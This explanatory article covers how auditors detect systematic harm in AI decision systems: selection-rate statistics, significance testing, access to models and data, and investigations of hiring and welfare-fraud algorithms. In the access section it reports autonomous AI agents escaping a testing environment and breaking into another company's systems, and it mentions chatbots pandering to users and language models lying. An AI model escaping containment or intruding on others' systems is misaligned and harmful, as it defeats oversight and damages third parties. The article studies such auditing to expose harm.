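# Detecting systematic harm in AI products from patterns of decisions

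## What a pattern of decisions can show that one decision cannot

Companies and public agencies use AI to help decide who gets a job interview or a loan and who is flagged for a fraud inspection, and many people ask chatbots for advice on health, money and politics. Some harm from these products is plain in a single case, as when a system refuses a loan because it has mixed up two people with the same name. Systematic harm is harder to see because each decision looks defensible, and the damage appears only when someone counts many decisions together. Statisticians, lawyers, regulators and journalists do this counting, and they took many of their methods from older investigations of discrimination by landlords, employers and the police.

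Suppose a lender approves strong loan applications, refuses weak ones and leaves borderline ones to a scoring system. A borderline applicant might have a steady income but a short credit history, and the lender's policy allows either approval or refusal. Over a year, the system approves 52% of borderline applicants from one group and 44% from another, although the two groups are equally likely to repay.

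A reviewer who checks whether a refusal in the second group was reasonable will conclude that it was, because the credit history is short and the policy permits refusal on that ground. Reviewing 500 such files would give the same result each time, since either decision is reasonable on a borderline file. Counting works because it compares how often each group is approved. The lender approved 520 of 1,000 applicants in the first group and 440 of 1,000 in the second. If group membership made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about once in 3,000 years of such lending. With 50 applicants in each group, the same percentages would be very weak evidence of a difference, since luck would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that auditors who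 compare bare percentages with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

Even people who have all the figures in front of them can overlook a gap. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), subjects saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company that underpaid one sex. They easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but had more trouble detecting the underpayment when this didn't happen in any department. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that people also judge a decision-maker differently depending on whether they see the successful or the unsuccessful candidates, because they overlook what they could infer about the other list, so a lender's approvals are a poor guide without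 its refusals.

Professionals who work case by case are no better a safeguard. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 successive pairs. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some from one that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had no advice. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. The advice had only a weak effect on any one choice. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet participants without advice favoured women, and the discriminatory AI shifted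 that preference to men. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the work, concludes that organisations must keep monitoring outcomes and cannot rely on individual oversight alone.

In real data, unlike in the example of the invented lender, someone has to establish which people are "equally qualified". *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses all the recorded information to predict the outcome that may legitimately matter, such as repayment, and then compares decisions about people with the same predicted value. The paper applies this method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. After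 each stop, the officer had to fill in a form giving reasons, such as "furtive movements". That looks like an explanation on a single form, but across all the forms, furtive movements correlated with race and were a poor guide to who had a weapon. Only 1.7% of frisks found one. At the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the frisk rate was about 15 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for white people.

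That figure depends on the risk estimates, since nobody knows what the pedestrians who weren't frisked were carrying. Jung and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if their estimates were wrong, on average, by as much as half of the 1.7% rate, and large gaps remained. Police officers made these decisions, but the same calculation works on an algorithm's output.

### Three forms of harm

Investigators most often look for a gap between groups, like the lender's. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by one company's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black candidates went to positions where the algorithm put Black candidates at a marked disadvantage. For those positions, Black candidates' success rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most successful group (an impact ratio below 0.8),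 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

Harm can also fall on the same person repeatedly. In the same data, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all ten, more than chance would produce. Each employer had turned down one applicant among thousands, so it had no reason to notice. How bad this is remains disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to this worry, questions whether it matters that an algorithm passes someone's file to a human recruiter, apart from whether that person gets the job.

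Some influence is so slight or so rare that it matters only because a product has many users. Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and talks someone out of seeing a doctor in one of every 10,000. A tester who read 100 conversations would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though 1,000 people a day got the bad advice. Those people might not belong to any particular group, so comparing groups could miss them too.

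### The basic terms

A *decision pattern* is what a system's decisions look like when someone counts many of them together. In the hiring study, the screening algorithms came from pymetrics, a *vendor*, which is a company that builds a system. The 156 employers that used them on applicants were *deployers*. A deployer sees only its own applicants, while a vendor may see the same person apply to several firms.

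Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The *label*, the recorded outcome that engineers train a model to predict, was whether a profile belonged to a current employee. This label marks people whom the employer had hired and then picked as examples, who may or may not be the people who do the job well.

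The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a recommendation. Over the whole dataset it was 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. A *protected group* is one that discrimination law covers, usually by race, sex, religion, national origin or age. The games contained no overt information about membership in these groups, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, but selection rates still differed. Such gaps can arise through a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for another, as language skill can stand in for ethnicity.

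An *audit* is an organised examination of a system's decisions for harm. The term "audit study" is narrower. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes it as a field experiment on a real decision-maker, such as sending employers pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The US housing department pioneered the technique in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority buyers and renters. *Disclosure* is when a system's vendor or deployer releases information about the system to the public, a regulator or the people it affects.

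### Why an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person

When human decisions show a gap, its cause is often impossible to establish. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A human manager who has rejected a woman for a job may lie about why, or may not know, since a large body of psychology finds that people misreport the causes of their own choices. If a lawyer asks what he would have done with an identical man, he can only guess. His past decisions may not help either, because a firm that has filled a post ten times in five years, and can point to 20 qualifications that might matter, has hardly any pairs of applicants similar enough to compare.

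The kind of software Kleinberg and colleagues describe consists of two programs. The *trainer* uses records of past cases to produce the *screener*, which scores each new applicant. Someone must first choose the outcome the trainer should predict, the variables it may use, and the training procedure, including the past cases. If a police force hiring officers chooses arrests as the outcome, the applicants likely to make many arrests will rank highest, whereas choosing rapport with residents will produce a different ranking. A human panel looking for "good officers" also chooses an outcome, but does not write it down.

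Because these choices leave objects behind, an investigator can experiment on them:

- *Querying the screener.* The investigator changes one characteristic of an applicant and sees whether the score moves, or runs a whole population through the screener and compares the groups.
- *Rerunning the trainer.* The investigator substitutes another outcome or another set of past cases and sees whether the gap shrinks. If a fresh run on the firm's own materials predicts much better than the firm's screener did, the firm may have built a poor one on purpose.

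Neither experiment requires understanding the code. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what such a program will do by reading it, and their argument depends on being able to run it.

The argument depends on the law requiring companies to store every component, including training data, and open them to examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, detection could become harder than it is with people. They also describe cases where this condition isn't met. Search engines and advertising systems are retrained so continuously that their owners may keep no earlier version to examine, and vendors that sell to public agencies guard the workings of their products as intellectual property. A year later, Sunstein (2020), one of the four authors, still made the claim conditional, writing that algorithms can "potentially" help, given the right legal changes.

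The hiring study supports the technical half of this. Bommasani and colleagues fed stored game results to the models for positions the applicants had never applied to, and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. No researcher could ask the hiring managers for 1,746 positions to judge 3 million people. The legal half looks weaker, because the researchers needed an agreement with pymetrics that required them to keep company information secret and ended their access in December 2025.

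The comparison itself is also open to objection. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the fairness textbook, points out that decisions on hiring, credit and admissions were rarely made by one inscrutable person. Institutions made them, under rules that often required reasons and allowed appeals. Software can remove those protections. An applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains an error, but an online form may have no field for it. This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because a system can be easier to audit than the office it replaced even if a single applicant finds it harder to challenge.

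### Which individual was wronged

If the hypothetical lender had approved the second group at the first group's rate, it would have approved 520 applicants from the second group instead of 440. So about 80 of that group's 560 refusals, one in seven, come from whatever caused the gap. The files don't show which 80. The gap is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but it can't show that any particular applicant would otherwise have got her loan. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it required proof of discrimination in the particular case.

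A pattern can also leave the source of a harm unclear. Kleinberg and colleagues note that African Americans make up 15% of college-age Americans but 6% of students at top private universities. They think this is more than enough to show that there are important barriers somewhere in American life, but one cannot tell from the figures whether those barriers come from admissions committees or from much earlier schooling.

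If an investigator has access to the algorithm and group membership is among its inputs, they can change it in each refused file and list the refusals that turn into approvals. But Jung and colleagues observe that models in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take protected traits as inputs. Without that input, the investigator can't run this test. The gap between groups arises through proxies or the label, which affect everyone's score a little, so the investigator can estimate how many people lost out but can't identify them.

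### The order of work

Audits differ a good deal in what their authors can get hold of, but the work tends to run in this order:

1. The auditor obtains the decisions, either as records from the vendor or deployer or by submitting cases from outside and collecting the answers.
2. The auditor settles which groups to compare, which decision counts as favourable and which tests to use. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that no single test establishes fairness, so this choice takes moral reasoning and knowledge of the field. It is best made before the counting starts, since someone who tries enough tests will find a gap by luck.
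3. The auditor counts, checks any gap against chance, and counts again within each job, stage and vendor, and for each person where the records allow it.
4. Where the true outcomes are known, the auditor compares the mistakes that the system makes about each group. Where the system will accept test cases, the auditor submits pairs that differ in one trait.
5. If a gap survives, the auditor looks for its source in the label, the variables, the training records or conditions outside the system.
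6. Only then comes the judgement whether the gap is wrongful and what, if anything, to change. Passing the tests does not certify that a system is fair.
7. After a change, the auditor repeats the count to see whether the gap has closed.

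## Getting access to decisions, models and data

How much an auditor can learn about the lender depends on what the lender lets them see. An outsider can submit made-up applications and record the decisions. A regulator may be able to demand a year of decisions, and the lender's own analysts can inspect the scoring model and the records used to train it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company's internal teams have full access, regulators and trusted outside auditors have at least partial access, and academics and campaign groups can usually only test the product from outside. These last two groups are the most independent, but they tend to have the least access.

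Researchers use *black-box access* to mean testing from outside and *white-box access* to mean full access to a model's internals. They use *grey-box* for anything in between, though some mean a partial view inside the model and others mean access to the deployer's logs.

### From the outside in

Querying the product takes the least cooperation from the company. It shows how the system treats cases the auditor chose, including pairs that differ in one trait. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system and the method works however the system is built. But querying can't reveal the approval rate among a lender's real applicants. If the made-up applicants all have long credit histories, the auditor will miss a gap that affects only people with short ones.

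Researchers can find out what real people receive by copying public pages automatically, downloading posts through an interface that the platform provides, or asking volunteers to donate their own histories. These records matter most for feeds and chatbots, where every user sees something different. However, platforms can withdraw access. X, formerly Twitter, ended its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms* (2026). Volunteers may also differ from other users, and their histories don't show what the system held back.

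*Decision logs* are a deployer's records of each case and what the system did with it. They let an auditor calculate selection rates across everyone the system judged and, if each person has a lasting identifier, follow one person across many applications. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that a firm using another company's model typically holds the logs and the instructions it gave the model, but not the model's internals or training data. Logs alone can't show what would have happened if an applicant's details had been different.

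Records also contain only what someone chose to keep. The lender's log would show repayment only for the applicants it approved. Denmark's welfare agency told Amnesty International that it held no demographic data on the people its fraud models had scored. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of Amnesty's investigation, the agency also said it continually overwrote its information on high-risk cases, which left no history to examine.

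With the *model file*, an auditor can run any number of cases in private, so the company can't recognise the tests and adjust the answers. But the file contains no data about the applicants. A model might lower an applicant's score for a short credit history and raise it for a steady job, and the auditor can't work out the overall effect on each group being compared without knowing how many of its members have both.

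*Training data and internal documents* help an auditor find where a pattern came from, because they show what the model was trained to predict, the past cases it learned from and what the organisation knew. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code behind Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, it found a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script. But training records are a poor guide to a system's present effects. Rotterdam's records covered people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of its welfare recipients.

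### Is testing from outside enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing an AI system only from the outside is not enough. The system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and failures may remain even if they find none. A company that knows the test cases can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Testers who do find a fault learn little about its cause. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

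Their example is a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. From outside, auditors can only compare its replies to people who present themselves as conservative or liberal. With internal access, they could train a simple program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program failed, that would suggest the model had no information to base pandering on, which is better evidence that it doesn't pander than any number of inoffensive replies.

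Companies object that deeper access puts their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy the model. Or they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, and accept the kind of confidentiality duties that bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues concede that designing a remote connection that is both flexible and secure enough is an open research problem.

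Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that outsiders examining the most advanced systems were still often limited to querying them, and only at the developer's discretion. Access remained limited even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

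Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), who recount this episode in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different kinds of access help auditors. They trained 1,650 small models and measured how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups. They then trained other networks, acting as auditors, to estimate that gap from 4 to 100 queries. For the larger auditor networks, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Letting an auditor network see inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which an auditor can see from outside.

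In a second experiment, the simulated company sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different case from the one it was asked about. Auditor networks that saw only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made. Detection improved as networks saw more of the model's internals. In a third experiment, on lies told by language models, detectors with full access were almost perfect on the kind of lie they had trained on but much worse on new kinds. For one new kind, seeing more of the internals made them even less accurate.

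These results narrow the 2024 argument without refuting it. Casper and colleagues worry most about rare failures that ordinary tests miss, whereas a gap between groups appears in ordinary cases if there are enough of them. More cases help measure such a gap better than seeing inside the model does, provided the company answers honestly. But Goyal and colleagues drew their queries from the same population in which they measured the true gap. Outside auditors seldom have that advantage, and must guess what the lender's applicants are like.

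### How four investigations got in

Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to obtain the Rotterdam model, which the city had used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The newsroom sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the training code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. After months of sometimes contentious negotiation, it also handed over the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of each variable in a web file. The reporters found the real records behind the charts in the web file's source code, though without names, phone numbers or postcodes.

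The city said this "should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer. The reporters moved the data to a secure location, consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep it until after publication, since European data protection law has exemptions for journalism. A commercial auditor might not have been able to keep it. Even with this material, Lighthouse Reports had no figures on the model's accuracy for each group. It could test whether women received higher risk scores than men, but not whether investigators had found fraud more often among women.

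Amsterdam was far more forthcoming than Rotterdam. In early 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data on a similar model that the city was developing. The city provided documents and code at once, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. These showed how many people in each group the model had flagged rightly and wrongly, information the journalists had lacked in Rotterdam. The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood.

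The arrangement was slow, and the journalists had to trust the totals they were given. They acknowledge that the city could have supplied wrong or fabricated numbers, although they saw no sign of it and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. They were more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier work. Some of the new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

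In late 2022, two French campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, persuaded the national commission on access to administrative documents that the family benefits agency, the CNAF, should release the source code for earlier versions of its fraud model. The newspaper Le Monde followed with its own request in June 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the agency sent complete code for the models it had used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020. In the code for the current model, it replaced most variable names with labels such as "variable_1".

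The 2014 model was simple enough to understand from its code alone. It added up a weight for each of 33 facts about a household and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. But the agency had already retired the model, and the journalists had no household records to run through it. Having a child aged 12 to 18 raised a score, while being over 34 lowered it. Many parents of teenagers are over 34, and without records the journalists couldn't tell how often the two effects offset each other in real families. The agency released totals for more than 700,000 investigations, but no outcomes by group.

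The researchers who studied pymetrics negotiated a contract, which Bommasani and colleagues reprint. The contract let pymetrics read a draft 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but not veto or edit the findings. Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, but the researchers would have kept the right to publish what they had already found. They still relied on the company's honesty, because pymetrics supplied the records and ran the simulations on its own models. The records also didn't include race for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data.

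For an earlier audit of the same company, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), pymetrics gave university researchers access to its source code, documentation and representative datasets. The researchers didn't tell the company in advance which tests they would run, according to *Algorithm Audits*, a web page that links to the agreements between the two sides. pymetrics funded the study, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors found that, during training, pymetrics had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. Unlike the later study's records, this material couldn't show how real applicants fared.

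### Who gets examined

All four organisations were unusual in releasing something substantial. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give Lighthouse Reports that level of access. The Danish agency sent Amnesty redacted documents and repeatedly refused a joint audit. According to GIJN, it argued that the data was too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters.

Requests to government agencies in the United States often fail because private vendors built the software. Feathers, a reporter, writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that many agencies never replied when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked about one vendor's fraud-detection system. Others released contracts that provided for tests of the system, then withheld the results or resisted releasing them, claiming they were proprietary.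 He adds that agencies regularly deny his own requests, citing trade secrets.

The systems that outsiders have examined closely are therefore a skewed sample. The journalists concluded that Amsterdam had been so open because it had worked hard to build a fair model, so its results may not generalise to cities that took less care. Organisations that grant access also risk bad publicity, which those that refuse avoid. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

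Querying from outside largely avoids this problem because auditors don't need an invitation, which is a strong advantage when the product is open to the public. It doesn't work for a welfare agency's fraud model, because nobody outside the agency can submit invented households and read the scores.

### The EU's right of access for researchers

A legal right to data would make auditors less dependent on companies' goodwill. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, creates one for researchers. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU and covers research on "systemic risks" such as illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections or children. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added ChatGPT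 to the list of covered services in August 2026.

Researchers have two ways to apply, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, explains. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For non-public data, such as records of how a platform profiles its users, they must go through a national regulator. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, reports the conditions as Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described them in September 2026:

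- Applicants must belong to an academic institution and be free of commercial interests, though they need not be based in the EU.
- The data must not be publicly available by other means.
- Applicants must meet security standards and assess the risks to people's privacy.
- A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

The regulator in the country where the platform is established, most often Ireland, makes the final decision and may first question applicants over several rounds. By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

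Companies and researchers also disagree about what the law covers. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines "data", so platforms can interpret it as ready-made, anonymised totals. Such totals would not show what one person saw over a month.

ChatGPT's place on the list could eventually let researchers study conversations that outsiders can't collect at scale. But the Commission designated it as a search engine, because the Act has no category for very large AI services, and it isn't yet clear how much of its data researchers can obtain. The right of access doesn't cover lenders, welfare agencies or vendors such as pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues urge legislators to consider a similar requirement for hiring algorithms.

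## Measuring a gap between groups

Once an auditor has the decisions, the basic calculation is simple arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening system selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here the men, which gives 0.8.

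### The four-fifths rule

Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the system had selected one woman fewer. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination.

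The guidelines allowed for judgement on both sides of 0.8. Under the text then in force (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it was based on small numbers, or if special recruiting had brought in an unusual set of applicants. When the numbers were too small to rely on, the agencies could consider results from a longer period or from use of the same procedure elsewhere.

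The rule has now lost its federal backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines were unconstitutional, objecting that they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent and so pushed them to take race into account. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. The June opinion did not change the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims over unequal results, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The impact ratio is also still used as a measurement, and a New York City law requires employers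 to publish it for some hiring tools.

One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud model flags 1% of one group and 5% of another, so members of the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation. If the auditor instead counts the people who were not flagged, the rates are 99% and 95%, and the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. Publishing both rates with the ratio lets readers calculate it either way.

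### Could luck explain the gap?

Even if a system treats men and women alike, men may do better in a given batch of applicants, just as a fair coin sometimes comes up heads 60 times in 100. The usual check is the *pooled two-proportion z-test*, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics data. It divides the observed gap by the gap that luck typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

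p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 90 out of 200, or 0.45. The square root is about 0.07, so a gap of around 7 percentage points would not be unusual. The actual gap is 10 points, so z is about 1.4.

By convention, analysts call a gap *statistically significant* when z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because luck alone would produce a value that large 5% of the time. Luck would produce a value of at least 1.4 about 16% of the time, so the gap in the example is not statistically significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but z rises to about 4.5, which luck would produce about seven times in a million.

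The 16% is the chance of seeing such a gap if the system treats men and women alike. It is easy to misread as the chance that the system treats them alike.

Even when the auditor has every decision and the software always gives the same applicant the same answer, the gap depends partly on who happened to apply. The test helps an auditor judge whether the gap would be likely to appear again with a new batch of similar people. The formula also treats every application as separate evidence. If one woman applies ten times and gets ten similar answers, she counts ten times, although her applications provide little more evidence than one would.

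Without a test of this kind, the four-fifths rule raises many false alarms about small groups. If everyone has a 50% chance of selection and each group has 20 members, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance nearly half the time. With 100 members in each group, this still happens about 12% of the time.

### Why size and significance both matter

The four-fifths rule can also pass a gap that costs many people a chance. If a system selects 50% of men and 49% of women, the ratio is 0.98, yet women lose 10,000 selections for every million who apply. Finding such a gap takes a great deal of data. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

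n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning it would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. For rates of 50% and 49%, the test needs about 39,000 men and 39,000 women. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed.

About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect the original ten-point gap. With only 100 in each, the test would miss a real gap of that size about seven times in ten. A small audit that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, and a vendor hoping for a clean result has little reason to pay for a larger audit.

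Significance alone can mislead because even a tiny gap can be significant in a large dataset. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% give a z of about 2.8, which is significant, although the impact ratio is 0.996. Readers can't tell whether a large z comes from a wide gap or a large dataset unless the auditor also reports the size of the gap.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. The first condition excludes small gaps, and the second excludes gaps that could easily be due to chance. But a single decision can change the result. If a system selects 500 of 1,000 men, the gap counts as adverse impact when it selects 399 of 1,000 women but not when it selects 400.

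A confidence interval avoids the hard cutoff by giving a range of gaps that fit the data. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the data fit anything from a slight advantage for women to a very large one for men. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14 points. The corresponding interval for the impact ratio is about 0.73 to 0.88, so even with 2,000 applicants, it is unclear whether the system's true ratio is above or below 0.8.

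It also helps to count the selections a group has lost. In the pymetrics data, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5% against Asian applicants. Yet Asian applicants would have gained 29,320 recommendations, and Black applicants 11,513, if the algorithms at those positions had recommended each group at the same rate as the most selected group. Asian applicants lost more in total because many more of them applied.

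### Testing many gaps at once

An auditor who examines each job separately runs many tests, and some may look significant by chance. If a system treats men and women alike in each of 20 jobs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant gap, assuming independent tests at the 5% significance level.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that with five tests each gap must pass at 1%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real gaps. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which takes its name from two statisticians, tolerates a few false alarms. It limits them to an average of 5% of the gaps that the auditor reports. The steps are:

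1. Calculate a *p-value* for each job, which is the chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.
2. Sort the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Give each job a limit, equal to its place in the list divided by the number of jobs, times 0.05.
4. Find the last job in the list whose p-value is within its limit. Report that job and every job above it.

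Here is an example with five jobs:

| Job | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| E | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

The auditor would report jobs A to D without a correction, only job A with the stricter correction, and jobs A, B and C with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Job B is over its own limit but is still reported because job C, where the evidence is slightly weaker, is within its limit.

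In the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, the correction reduced the share of tested positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so nearly all of the apparent cases could have been luck. The researchers add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. That seems right, because an investigator can drop a case that proves to be a false alarm, but publishing it as a finding would be making a false claim.

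Chance can also create a gap when an auditor compares several groups with whichever one did best. Suppose four groups of 100 people all have a true selection rate of 50%. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 55% and the other three will be about 48%, so a typical impact ratio will be about 0.88 even though the system treats all four groups alike.

### When nobody recorded the group

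The auditor must know who belongs to which group to make any of these calculations. The pymetrics records lacked race for most applicants, and official data on American workers may become scarcer too. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, so they could not show selection rates among applicants, but investigators often consulted them first when opening an inquiry. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that it can still subpoena such data when it needs to.

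Most auditors leave out the people whose group they don't know. This is safe only if those people fared much like the others in their group. To see how much could be wrong, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have. If the system selected *a* of the *n* people known to be in the group, and *x* further people are of unknown group, the true rate lies between these bounds:

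a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x)

For the men in the running example, a is 50 and n is 100. Suppose another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank, so x is 50, and that all of them were men. If the system rejected every one, the men's selection rate would be 50 out of 150, or 33%. If it selected every one, the rate would be 100 out of 150, or 67%. The recorded rate of 50% could therefore be wrong by up to 17 points in either direction.

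The same calculation for the women gives a rate between 27% and 60%. Dividing this by the men's recorded rate of 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to published New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, that share fell to 28%.

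An auditor with the decision logs can narrow the range without asking anyone their sex, because the logs show which people of unknown sex the system selected. Suppose it selected 20 of those 50 people and rejected 30. The men's rate is lowest if the 30 rejected were men and the 20 selected were women, which gives 50 out of 130, or 38%. It is highest in the reverse case, at 70 out of 120, or 58%. The range shrinks from 33 percentage points to 20.

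Some audits also recommend a fix, and that recommendation can be unstable even when the demographic data is complete. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that chose between five ways of building a model. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the model-building step changed the choice in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, but with a new random starting point and a fresh sample of data, changed it in 54%, so the instability came mostly from the audit procedure itself. Tomar used complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show that missing labels are harmless to that measurement.

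### Estimating race from names and addresses

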